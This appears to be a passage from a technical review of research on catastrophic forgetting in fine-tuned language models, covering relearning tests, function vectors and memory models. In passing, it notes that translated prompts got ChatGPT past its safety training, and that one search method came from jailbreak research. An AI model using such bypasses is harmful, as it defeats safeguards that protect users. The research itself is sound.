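*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports CKA scores of 0.41 to 0.61 in the middle layers of ten open models, but these figures are not reliable enough to use. The paper also gives results for fine-tuning ten closed models, including Claude Fable 5, without explaining how an outside researcher could have done it. It doesn't describe the computing resources for fine-tuning open models with over a trillion parameters, and it describes the learning rate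 as both constant and decaying.

*RL's Razor* (2025) contains a better-documented comparison, using a variant of CKA on random Wikipedia paragraphs. Models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, kept a similarity of 0.94 to the original. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers changed the hidden states much more, though performance on the new task was similar. The scores alone can't measure how much of that change was a loss of information.

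### Patching in whole hidden states

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov also describes an activation patching experiment that replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden states with ones saved from the original model and measured how much of the old performance came back. Even a sound experiment of this kind would not show that the skill had survived fine-tuning, because the original model's hidden states may already contain the answer.

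Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a 30-layer model has computed the capital of France by layer 20. If researchers copy its hidden states for every token at that layer into the fine-tuned model, the output will be "Paris" as long as the last ten layers can still turn those states into a word. This would happen even if fine-tuning had erased all information about capital cities from the first 20 layers. Copying in the states after the final layer would test only the output matrix.

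Patching at an early layer is more informative because it leaves more of the computation to the fine-tuned model. If the states from layer 5 don't contain the answer but the fine-tuned model still produces it, the remaining 25 layers must be able to compute it. Function vectors also avoid the problem, because they specify the task without containing the answer to the question.

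## Evidence from relearning

A relearning test retrains the fine-tuned model on some old material and, unlike a probe, requires the model itself to produce the old answers. Fast recovery suggests that the old skill survived, because reconnecting stored knowledge to the output should take less training than acquiring it did. But this evidence is weak on its own, because the retraining data contain the old answers. The model may be learning them afresh, and a language model may need only a few updates to learn a single fact.

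*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) measures how much earlier learning speeds up relearning. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, learned a set of invented facts. In a matched condition, the same names and answers appeared equally often but were never paired. Training on other new facts then weakened what the model had learned. When Zhou retrained it on each original fact separately, the log-odds of the right answer rose by an average of 0.177 more over the first 16 updates if the model had learned the fact before, a factor of about 1.2 in the odds. Relearning a fact took about 18% fewer updates than learning an entirely new one. Earlier training on a wrong answer to the same question gave no such advantage, so practice with the question doesn't explain the effect.

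The old facts had therefore left a trace, but the model took only slightly longer to learn new facts than to relearn old ones. The forgetting was only partial. When Zhou tried to deepen it with wrong answers and a higher learning rate, the model broke down altogether.

As with probes, researchers can rule out fresh learning by testing the model on old items that were left out of the retraining, provided these are unrelated to the retrained items. If retraining on one person's birthplace also brings back an unrelated person's birthplace, the model must have kept some information about the second person. Researchers take the same precaution after deliberately removing knowledge from a model. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), for example, the retraining text leaves out direct answers to the test questions.

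This control can't show that the information was intact, however, because left-out items also improved in Hinton and Plaut's network with its blurred memories.

### An experiment with invented biographies

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, built an experiment around this control. Three of them had earlier run the probing study *Learn or Recall?*. They introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance on old material that doesn't come from loss of the stored knowledge. The experiment had four steps:

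1. A transformer with random initial weights learned from biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birthday, birth city, university, major, company and company city.
2. The model learned an old task, which was to answer questions about people from the biographies, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" This taught it no new facts.
3. It then trained on the same kinds of question about 20,000 people it had never encountered, so it had to learn their attributes from the answers.
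4. At various points, the researchers retrained the model on half of the old task's data for one pass and tested it on the other half.

Accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on the new task. By then the model had seen 7,200 new questions (48 per step), or 6% of the new data. Retraining at that point on half of the people from the old task restored accuracy on the other half to nearly 100%. At the end of training on the new task, after about 25 passes through the data, the same retraining still restored it to 96%.

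The retraining was long, since half of the old data came to at least 150,000 questions. The evidence that the old knowledge survived is therefore the result on the held-out people, not the speed of recovery. Guessing can't explain this result, because the researchers drew most attributes independently. They used 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 companies and over 67,000 birthdays, so a guess at any of these would be right at most 1% of the time. The company city can be inferred from the company, but only if the model first recalls the company.

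The figures for the initial collapse and the recovery aren't strictly comparable. Zheng and colleagues measured the collapse by the probability of the answer's first token, but counted a recovered answer as correct only if every token was right. By that stricter standard, accuracy at the end of the new task was 11% without retraining and 96% with it.

Instability at the start of training doesn't seem to be the cause either. Lowering the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0000005 only delayed the collapse, from about 200 steps to 1,000. The size of the new task mattered more. With only 20 or 200 new people per task, there was little forgetting to recover from.

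### Task alignment and knowledge

Zheng and colleagues summarise their explanation as

Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge

where alignment is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The plus sign can't be literal, because the model had nearly all the knowledge and still scored only 11%. A product fits better, as in the earlier formula that multiplied the ability to do a task by the ability to recognise it. If knowledge stands at 96%, an accuracy of 11% implies an alignment of about 0.12.

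Here, alignment must mean more than recognising the kind of question, since the old and new questions have the same form. The old task taught the model to look up facts from the biographies, but the model was given no biographies of the new people, so the same lookup gives wrong answers for them. The quickest way to reduce these errors may be to disrupt the lookup for every name, old or new. This is a conjecture, but it fits the paper's finding that, at the start of the new task, the weight changes that reduced the loss on that task also sharply increased the loss on the old task.

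The researchers also looked for this disruption in the weights. For each stage of training, they found the main directions in which the update changed each weight matrix. They then measured the average angle between one stage's directions and the space spanned by another's. An angle near 0° means both stages changed the weights in the same space, and an angle near 90° means they changed them in separate spaces.

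During the first 150 steps of training on the new task, the weight updates stayed close to the space that training on the old task had used. Later updates moved into a very different space, especially in the bottom layers and the input embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token). Zheng and colleagues concluded that the first 150 steps mainly undo the old alignment.

The angles alone don't establish this. They don't depend on the update's sign, so an update that strengthened the old alignment would give the same small angle as one that reversed it. They also depend on how many directions an update uses. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is typically only about 30° from a subspace with three-quarters of the dimensions.

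Blocking the supposed undoing didn't help much either. The researchers recorded the direction of the first 150 steps, averaged it over ten runs, and retrained the model while preventing movement along the average direction. Accuracy on the old task reached 13% at best. They attribute this result to variation between runs, whose directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4.

Research on deliberate removal gives some independent support to the idea that a question's form matters. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on text in the same format but with different names restored the removed answers, while retraining on text about the same names in a different format did not.

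### Orthogonal updates and frozen layers

Zheng and colleagues also offer a theory of how weights can change without destroying old information. They simplify the transformer to a stack of linear layers, each of which turns its input x into x + Wx. An update ΔW then adds ΔWx to the output. Their main assumption is that WᵀΔW = 0, which gives

(Wx)·(ΔWx) = xᵀWᵀΔWx = 0

The new contribution is therefore at right angles to the layer's old one and leaves it intact. A further assumption is that each W has size at most δ and each ΔW has size at most ε, where both δ and ε are small. With L layers, the final hidden state then moves by at most about Lε(1 + δ)^(L−1) times the length of the input. Freezing some layers leaves fewer to contribute to this shift.

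The main assumption is strict, because if W is square and has full rank, only ΔW = 0 satisfies it. The limit on the final shift depends only on the sizes of the matrices, so it holds for small updates in any direction. It also doesn't justify freezing the bottom layers rather than the top ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and add an assumption, based on the measured angles, that only the bottom layers have orthogonal updates. The theory is better at explaining why information survives than why accuracy collapses, because a readout that used only the directions of Wx would keep working after such an update.

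Freezing helped in practice. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on the old task at 11%. Freezing the input embeddings and the bottom seven layers, and stopping once accuracy on the new task passed 99%, raised old-task accuracy to 44%. Among the other methods that used no old data and learned the new task equally well, the best reached 23%. Replay reached 77% when the researchers stored a fifth of the old data and 81% when they stored half.

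These results show that changes in the bottom layers contribute to forgetting, but not whether those changes overwrite facts or disrupt the route to them. Freezing a layer would protect both the facts stored there and the route to facts stored elsewhere. Freezing can also hinder learning. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned ten batches of facts in sequence, freezing one layer after the first batch raised average accuracy from 62% to 71%, but freezing three layers from the start lowered it to 54%.

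### Is the disrupted alignment only a few tokens deep?

*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a more specific explanation, that training aligns only the first three to five tokens of an answer, so disrupting them makes the rest of the answer go wrong.

The evidence for this is poor. Wang scores each position by the cosine between the model's logits and a vector with a 1 for the right token and 0s for all the others. The depth of alignment is the number of positions before the score drops below 0.7. For Qwen2.5-3B, the score was 0.85 at the first token and 0.58 at the fifth.

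But this cosine doesn't measure how likely the right token is. If the right token has a logit of 20 and 150,000 others have logits of 1 or −1 in equal numbers, the right token has a probability above 99.9% but a cosine of only 0.05. A real model seems unlikely to score 0.85 by the formula as written.

The experiments also used classification tasks, whose answers are usually short labels and so provide little evidence about alignment ten tokens into an answer. Wang places the disruption mainly in the output layer and attributes this view to Zheng and colleagues, but they emphasised the bottom layers. The idea could still be right. A direct test would be to give the model the first few tokens of a correct answer and check whether it completes it, using answers whose openings don't give away the rest.

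### The missing 4%

In the biography experiment, the accuracy that retraining could restore fell from nearly 100% to 96% during the new task. Some of the facts that retraining didn't restore may have been overwritten. If about 4% of all 600,000 facts in the biographies were overwritten, the model would have lost about 24,000 facts while learning 120,000 new ones, or one for every five learned.

Alternatively, one pass of retraining may not have fully restored the alignment, or it may have damaged some of the held-out facts. The same procedure did little damage at step 150, when it restored nearly everything, but the facts may have become more fragile by the end. Longer retraining on the same half would help distinguish these possibilities, since incomplete alignment should keep improving while erased facts should stay lost. The 96% may also include weakened facts, because a right answer counts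 fully even if it barely outscores a wrong one.

Palit and colleagues provide some support for gradual erasure. In a transformer trained on similar biographies, recall partly recovered without any old data, then slowly eroded. They attribute the erosion to changes in individual facts that build up during training. Their results also limit how far the original finding generalises. When the new facts overlapped with all the old ones rather than only some, recall declined slowly and steadily instead of collapsing suddenly and then partly recovering.

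### From facts to skills

The held-out control works for facts because one fact needn't reveal another, but practicing a skill on some examples should improve performance on others. If a model retrained on some sums can then do different ones, it may have relearned addition. For skills, researchers therefore need to compare the model with a network that never had the skill, or show that the skill returns without practice.

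Zheng and colleagues found that training on a different task can restore a lost skill. They used TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks that a model learns one after another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71% on FOMC, a finance task, just after learning it. Its score fell to 37% after two more tasks and to zero after the next, a set of science questions. Training on arithmetic problems then brought it back to 62%.

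Most of the finance skill must have survived, because arithmetic training could hardly have taught it to the model. FOMC answers must be one of a few fixed labels, and even guessing should score above zero, so the model was probably answering in the wrong form. But the score on the science task fell from 59% to 25% after the arithmetic training and never recovered, and we can't tell from these scores whether that skill was hidden or partly erased.

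Jain, Kirk and colleagues had already used the first kind of comparison in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They trained a small transformer on several tasks, including counting how often the letter *a* appeared in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could keep counting *a* and add one. They call an added step like this a wrapper. If the old capability computes f(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper.

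When pretraining included very little practice at counting *b*, fine-tuning at a low learning rate produced this kind of wrapper. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and impaired performance on the new task. The researchers used examples of the old task to choose the neurons, but removing so few could hardly have created the ability to count. Linear probes could also still recover the number of *a*s from the hidden states.

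Retraining also suggested that fine-tuning had hidden the ability to count *a* rather than erased it. A network that had learned to count *b* but never *a* needed 4,500 steps to count *a* perfectly. Fine-tuned models that had once counted *a* needed only 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in pretraining, but 3,000 if *b* had made up just 0.1% of the counting examples.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with language models that wrote children's stories, after fine-tuning them to stop including plot twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a comparison model whose pretraining had contained no twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share rose to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the comparison model. But nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only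 16 stories. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% is two stories. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison model never reached.

Fine-tuning did change the old capability under some conditions. In the counting experiments, probe accuracy dropped when *b* had been rare in pretraining and the fine-tuning learning rate was a tenth of the average pretraining learning rate rather than a hundredth.

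The researchers also tested transformers whose weights they had set by compiling a program, so they knew exactly how the old skill worked. Gentle retraining could revive a compiled counter's old skill after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, but not after fine-tuning at 0.1. A second compiled model, which sorted letters and then picked one by rank, was more fragile. Learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001 could both destroy its sorting step, and only 0.0001 preserved it.

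The learning rate may therefore help explain why so much survived in the biography experiment, where the fine-tuning rate was 1/200 of the peak pretraining rate. Counting letters is also far simpler than a skill such as mathematical reasoning, which depends on many abilities. Fine-tuning could leave most of these abilities intact but damage one that the others need.

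## Evidence from new prompts and from vectors added to hidden states

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity of relearning tests by keeping the fine-tuned weights fixed and changing only the prompt or a hidden state. If the old performance returns, the weights must still hold whatever the intervention didn't supply. A recovery is therefore stronger evidence that the weights kept the skill when the intervention could have supplied less of it.

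### Moving a prompt away from the fine-tuning data

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning makes a language model more likely to infer that a prompt calls for a task from the fine-tuning data. If that is the only effect of fine-tuning, making the prompt for an old task look less like the fine-tuning data should restore the old ability.

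They tested this on small transformers that solved regression problems. Each prompt listed inputs x and their outputs y = w·x, with the same hidden weights w throughout, and ended with a new input whose output the model had to predict. In some pretraining prompts w came from a fixed list, and in others it could take any value. Fine-tuning only on weights from the list made the models worse at the problems where w could take any value.

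The researchers then multiplied every output in the prompt by a constant, such as 3. Since 3y = (3w)·x, the result is still a valid regression problem, but its weights no longer resemble any on the list. They divided the model's prediction by 3 to answer the original problem, which restored some of the lost performance. Multiplying by a constant adds no information about how to do regression, so the recovered part of the ability must have survived fine-tuning.

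Large language models are fine-tuned mostly on English data. Translating prompts into other languages recovered some of the in-context learning that instruction tuning had impaired. It also led ChatGPT to produce harmful content that safety training had suppressed.

A translated prompt doesn't contain the answer either, but a model may process different languages through partly separate routes. If fine-tuning erased something that only English prompts use, a French prompt wouldn't reveal the loss. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept both sound and text. After equal training on wrong answers through both routes, the models showed more forgetting about music when given a written description than when given a recording. Success through one route shows that the network can still reach the answer, but the usual route may be damaged.

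### Searching for a prompt that works

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported much fuller recovery in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained five open models on 15 classification tasks in sequence, with a written explanation for each answer. After the last task, a model might reply "Health and Wellness" when asked whether one sentence followed from another. That reply was a category from a task that sorted questions by topic. Overshadowing predicts this kind of error, because the wrong answer belongs to the new task.

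In one test, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a correct explanation and let it continue. Llama-2-13B needed the first 40% to regain its old performance on two sentence-comparison tasks, and the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B needed 80%. But the longer openings often gave away the answer. According to GPT-4o, the first 20% of an explanation did so in about 5% of cases, the first 40% in about a quarter, and the first 50% in nearly half. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models' partial recovery with only 20% is better evidence, because openings that short rarely contained the answer.

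In a second test, Sun and colleagues added a meaningless string of tokens to the instruction. For each task, they took 100 questions that the model had answered correctly before forgetting and incorrectly afterwards. They searched for a separate string for each question, and with these strings the model answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

This result is weaker than it looks, because each search targeted the right answer or the start of an explanation that led to it. The search method came from research on making models break their safety rules, so it is good at forcing particular outputs. Some tasks have only two or three possible labels, and the method might be able to force any of them. To check this, researchers could search for strings that lead to a wrong label. If those searches succeed equally often, the 90% figure is little evidence of what the model remembers.

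### How to build a function vector

A function vector is a less flexible intervention, because researchers add the same vector for every question. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built one for each task in three steps:

1. They gave the model prompts with several worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and recorded each attention head's output at the last token. For each head, they averaged these outputs over all the prompts for a task.
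2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average from step 1 and measured the increase in the probability of the right answer. A head's score was its average increase over many tasks and prompts.
3. They selected the heads with the highest scores, ten in the case of GPT-J, and added up their average outputs for the task in question.

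The second step is a form of activation patching. If ā is the average output of head h, its effect on one shuffled prompt is

effect(h) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, with output ā for h) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

The researchers added the vector to the last token's hidden state in one layer. On six simple tasks, this raised accuracy without worked examples from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama-2-70B. The researchers counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

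Because the vector is the same for every input, it can't by itself turn "hot" into "cold" and "big" into "small". Its effect also falls sharply when researchers add it in late layers, which suggests that the layers after it compute the answer. Todd and colleagues therefore describe the vector as triggering a procedure rather than carrying it out.

This is the main reason to think that function vectors can detect a hidden skill. But GPT-J's accuracy rose by 52 points even though nobody had fine-tuned it to forget these tasks. Without the vector, the model had only a bare word and no indication of what to do with it. A gain from adding a vector is therefore not enough to prove that the model had forgotten a skill and recovered it.

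### Knowing an answer and following an instruction

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues distinguished a model's knowledge from its ability to use that knowledge to follow instructions. They tested the same material in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model completes a text such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, it gives the number of the correct option from a list.

After Llama-2-7B-chat had learned six tasks in sequence, its average accuracy on four general tests had risen by 1.93 points in the knowledge form but fallen by 10.24 points in the instruction form. The knowledge had evidently survived. The researchers compared the model's scores for the permitted answers only, so the loss in the instruction form can't be due to stray answers from other tasks, and the model must have ranked the options' labels wrongly. It may have come to favour certain labels whatever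 the question, or lost some of its ability to match an answer to its label, which is itself a skill that fine-tuning could have overwritten.

Sun and colleagues object that the fine-tuning data consisted of instructions, while the knowledge test used plain text. The comparison therefore shows that knowledge survived in a format that fine-tuning hadn't used, but not whether the model could still apply that knowledge when following instructions.

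Jiang and colleagues built vectors in the same way as function vectors, but at the time called them instruction vectors. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, adding the vector raised accuracy from 24% to 68%. Subtracting it from a model that did well lowered accuracy from 52% to zero. Fine-tuning changed the vectors only slightly, and adding the original one restored the ability to follow the corresponding instruction. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly adds specialised patterns and doesn't erase old skills.

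### Changes in function vectors during fine-tuning

The 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues extended this work to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat, Llama-3-8B-chat and Mistral-7B-instruct. Each model learned several sequences of five tasks. Some sequences contained only classification tasks, some only text-generation tasks such as summarising, and some both. After each task, the researchers extracted function vectors for four general tests and measured their cosine similarity to the original vectors.

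Performance tended to fall and recover with the similarity. The closest reported match was on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description. During one sequence of generation tasks, similarity accounted for 87% of the variance in the HellaSwag score (R² = 0.873), but a sequence of five tasks gives only about six points to compare. A broader analysis, using 40 points per test from different models, sequences and stages, showed a clear correlation on three of the four tests. The exception was an object-counting test, on which the models hadn't forgotten. Two other measures, the similarity of the last layer's hidden states and the distance the weights had moved, were much less closely related to performance.

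The correlation makes function vectors useful for tracking forgetting, but both hypotheses predict it. The heads may have stopped passing on a representation of the right task while the skill remained, or fine-tuning may have damaged the heads and the skill together.

Forgetting was also worst on tests whose vectors least resembled the new task's vector. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a more unusual new task adds more varied functions, which makes the right one harder to find. They proposed this after seeing the result, and if forgetting happens because the model treats one task as another, one might equally expect it to be worst for the most similar tasks.

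### Adding and subtracting the vectors

Two interventions provide more direct evidence. In the first, the researchers took the function vector for an old task from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model's hidden state, which raised the HellaSwag score by an average of 7.3 points. In the second, they subtracted the vector for the task the model had just learned while it answered HellaSwag questions. After the fifth task, this raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1.

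The subtraction is particularly informative because its vector comes from the fine-tuned model and represents a different task, so it is unlikely to supply any skill at HellaSwag. The added vector does bring in some information from the original model, but far less than patching in whole hidden states would. One averaged vector can indicate which task to do, but it can hardly contain the computation for choosing between endings to 190 different descriptions. Most of what the fine-tuned model needs for the recovered answers must still be in its own weights.

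That argument applies only to the answers the model recovered. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 57.9 on HellaSwag before fine-tuning. If this was the model whose score rose from 39.5 to 49.1, subtracting the vector restored about half of the lost points. The other half may reflect hidden skill that subtracting this vector can't restore, or damage to the skill itself.

The gains are also uncertain. With 190 questions per test, 7.3 points is about 14 questions and 9.6 points is about 18. When adding the vector, the researchers tried five layers and reported the best result. If the vector changed some answers at random, the best of five attempts would still tend to beat the starting score. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another would remove this bias. In a separate experiment on the original model, random vectors had almost no effect, which makes chance a less likely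 explanation.

A more serious problem with that experiment is that function vectors also improved Llama-2-7B-chat's performance on several tasks, including a version of CommonsenseQA, before any fine-tuning. The gain on HellaSwag after fine-tuning may therefore include a benefit that the vector would have given the original model too. Measuring recovery would require subtracting the original model's gain on the same questions.

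### Is it the skill or the answer format that returns?

A function vector may also restore the format of an answer more than the skill behind it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from different kinds of prompt. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts, even when both kinds of prompt asked for a word's opposite.

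They then added these vectors to Llama-3.1-70B on prompts that mixed English opposites with French translations. When the word was "salty", a vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from multiple-choice prompts about opposites instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test, so some of the 7.3-point gain may come from the model returning to the right answer format. A random guess among four endings is right a quarter of the time, so guessing alone could produce the whole gain only if about 29% of the model's answers had been invalid beforehand. Counting the invalid answers would show how much of the gain guessing could explain.

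Opiełka and colleagues also identified heads that represent a concept in much the same way across formats. In each of the four models, the top ten of these heads included at most one of the top ten that make up function vectors. A function vector could therefore change a great deal while the model's more abstract representation of the concept stayed the same. The "concept vectors" they built from the format-independent heads had smaller effects than function vectors but worked more consistently across formats. Even the one built from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. If a concept vector restored a forgotten skill in a format it wasn't built from, a return of the format couldn't explain the recovery.

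### Worked examples make the loss larger

In the 2024 experiments, adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the fine-tuned model's average score by 14.67 points. The examples should have helped if the model had only lost track of which task the prompt called for. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 experiments. The table shows the change from the original model's average score on the four general tests after fine-tuning on one sequence of classification tasks and one of generation tasks.

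| Model | Classification, no examples | Classification, five examples | Generation, no examples | Generation, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | −4.5 | −19.6 | −3.3 | −9.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | +2.4 | −4.9 | −5.1 | −12.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-chat | −5.2 | −8.6 | −10.7 | −16.3 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | −0.7 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −12.7 |

The most extreme case was Llama-2-7B-chat on HellaSwag after fine-tuning on the classification tasks. Its score fell by 10.5 points without examples in the prompt. With five examples, it fell by 34.7 points to 24%, which is about chance.

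Jiang and colleagues reply that fine-tuning has also distorted the way the model infers a task from examples, so that the examples now activate the new task's vector. This is possible and fits Kotha and colleagues' finding that translating the prompt can restore in-context learning. But it makes the overshadowing hypothesis harder to test. If better performance with a clearer prompt counts as evidence of overshadowing, worse performance should count against it, unless an independent measurement shows that the examples activate the wrong task.

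Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning overwrote part of the models' skill at learning from examples, which the fine-tuning prompts did little to reinforce, while leaving their ability to answer HellaSwag questions largely intact. In that case, fine-tuning would have overwritten one skill and overshadowed the other.

### The same drift after full fine-tuning

Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, measured the same kind of drift and drew the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model. After training on a science task about whether one statement follows from another, the function vector's similarity to the original was 0.28, and only two of the ten most important heads were still in the top ten. After training on translation, the similarity was 0.58 and three heads remained. They take a large change in the vector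 as a sign that fine-tuning may have damaged or erased the circuit for the task.

The performance figures don't establish erasure, however. Accuracy on WinoGrande, the test of old abilities, fell almost to zero for these two tasks. WinoGrande offers two options per question, so even guessing would get about half right. As with the finance task in TRACE, a score near zero suggests the model was answering in the wrong form.

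They also trained a modified version of the model that avoided this loss. They duplicated the units in its feedforward blocks and halved the outputs of both copies, which left the model's behaviour unchanged. They then trained only the new copies. This version kept almost all of its WinoGrande accuracy, although only five of its original top ten heads remained in the top ten. A change in which heads matter most therefore doesn't reliably show that a skill is gone.

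Differences in how the groups fine-tuned their models may still explain part of the disagreement. In the 2025 experiments, Jiang and colleagues applied LoRA only to the matrices that produce queries and values, two of the components that attention heads use to select and copy information. The feedforward blocks, which many researchers regard as the main store of factual knowledge, stayed frozen. Fine-tuning couldn't overwrite those blocks, although changes in attention could alter their inputs. The experiments therefore give much less support to the conclusion that old functions also survive full fine-tuning, which can change every part of the network.

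### Training that holds the vectors in place

If changes in function vectors cause forgetting, preventing them should preserve old skills. The first version of this idea, from the 2024 paper, added the instruction vector during training at a strength that fell gradually from 1 to 0, and penalised differences between the model's outputs with and without the vector. Combined with four existing methods on one sequence of tasks, it turned an average loss of about 5 points on general tests into a gain of 0.16 points. The researchers tested it on only one model.

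The 2025 version minimises

loss on the new task + change in the selected heads + 0.08 × difference in outputs

The second term is the squared distance between the outputs of the ten selected heads and their outputs before training on the new task. The third compares the current model's output probabilities with those of the pre-training-on-that-task model when the new task's original function vector is added at layer 9. This third term encourages the model to learn the task through a function it already has, instead of forming a new one that competes with others.

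Ordinary sequential LoRA on the classification tasks had lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's average score on six general tests from 49.9 to 45.8, and the new method raised it to 49.8. With worked examples, the score had fallen from 54.4 to 27.7, and the new method raised it to 53.2. The model's average score on the new tasks also rose slightly, from 83.8 to 85.5. Across four existing methods and four task sequences, adding the new terms raised this model's general scores by an average of 5.4 points without worked examples and 17.5 points with them.

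The method didn't always help. When the researchers combined it with a penalty on changes to important weights, Llama-2-7B-chat's average on the new tasks in one sequence fell by 8.8 points. Mistral's general score fell by 2.4 points in another sequence.

These gains support the view that the selected heads matter, but they don't settle whether forgetting is overwriting or overshadowing. Holding the heads' outputs steady protects whatever those heads compute, so it would reduce forgetting under either hypothesis. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, a simpler method that doesn't use function vectors, also achieved much of the benefit. After the classification tasks, it recovered 16.6 points with worked examples, compared with 25.5 for the new method.

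## Evidence from removing part of the weight update

Researchers can also remove a small part of the weight update and see whether the old skill comes back without any old data. If it does, that is evidence for overshadowing. The evidence is stronger when they remove less of the update and the model keeps more of what it learned in fine-tuning.

But if part of the update had cancelled an old pattern in the weights, removing that part would restore the pattern. Researchers therefore need an independent reason to think that the part they removed hadn't erased the old pattern.

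### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. For each question about invented people, they randomly split the possible answers, such as birthplaces or employers, into two halves. The 2,000 people in set A had answers from one half, and the 2,000 in set B had answers from the other. They trained a small transformer with attention heads but no feedforward blocks on both sets together until it recalled them perfectly. They then trained it on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

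Recall of A fell to 12% within about 50 steps, before the model had learned most of the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned the rest, then slowly declined again, to 29% after 1,200 steps. Palit and colleagues call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion. The fine-tuning data included no facts from A, so the facts the model could recall again must have survived the collapse. Even at the lowest point, the right answer still ranked first within A's half of the answers for 86% of the old facts.

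A transformer with feedforward blocks went through the same phases, though its collapse was smaller. Recall of A fell to 53%, rose to 93% and then declined to 75%.

The end of the collapse depended on how much the model had learned, not on how long it had trained. In the attention-only model, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model always knew between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. With 125 new people instead of 500, however, the lowest point came when the model knew 89% of the new facts.

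### A shift common to all the old facts

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a minimal memory model that looks up an answer for each subject. A vector called a key represents the subject of fact i:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is a unit vector shared by all keys, e_i is a random unit vector specific to fact i, and α sets how similar the keys are. A matrix W₁ turns each key into a hidden state, h_i = W₁k_i. The model rescales this hidden state to a fixed length (normalisation), and a second matrix then converts it into logits.

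Suppose the model trains on n new facts. Let δ_b be the error for new fact b, meaning the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. Gradient descent changes W₁ at the rate −(1/n) Σ δ_b k_bᵀ. Multiplying this by the key of an old fact a shows how the old hidden state moves:

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b·k_a) δ_b

Each new fact thus pushes the old hidden state in proportion to the overlap between their keys. In a space with many dimensions, the random parts of the keys are nearly at right angles to one another and to μ, so every overlap is close to α. This leaves

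dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the mean error of the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact a is, so all the old hidden states move together. In simulations, this approximation was within 16% of the true movement until the end of the collapse.

The mean error is large at first because the model spreads its predictions for the new subjects over both halves of the vocabulary, while all the correct answers lie in one half. The errors therefore all push towards that half, and their differences over particular answers mostly cancel. The model also learns this shared part quickly. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the mean error enters every hidden state with a weight of 0.5, while the error for a single fact enters its own hidden state with a weight of only 1/128. The model therefore learns which half contains the new answers long before it learns which answer belongs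 to which subject. In the meantime, it ranks answers from the wrong half above the correct answers for the facts in A.

### Why the shift reverses

Normalisation fixes the total length of the hidden state, so a larger common shift shrinks the part that identifies the individual fact. If the individual part has length 1 and the common part, at right angles to it, has length s, normalisation scales the individual part by 1/√(1 + s²). A common part of equal length therefore shrinks it to 71% of its original length. In the simulations, the individual parts of the old hidden states had lost about a third of their length at the lowest point.

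This shrinkage initially helps the model with the new facts, because their individual parts strongly favor wrong answers, so training makes the shift grow. Once the individual parts favor the right answers, shrinking them hurts performance, and the same training reduces the shift. The old hidden states move back along with the new ones, and many old facts become readable again.

Palit and colleagues then removed each of the model's three ingredients in turn. When the keys had less in common, the collapse slowed until only gradual forgetting remained. Drawing the new answers from both halves also left only gradual forgetting, because the shift no longer favoured either half. Without normalisation, the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

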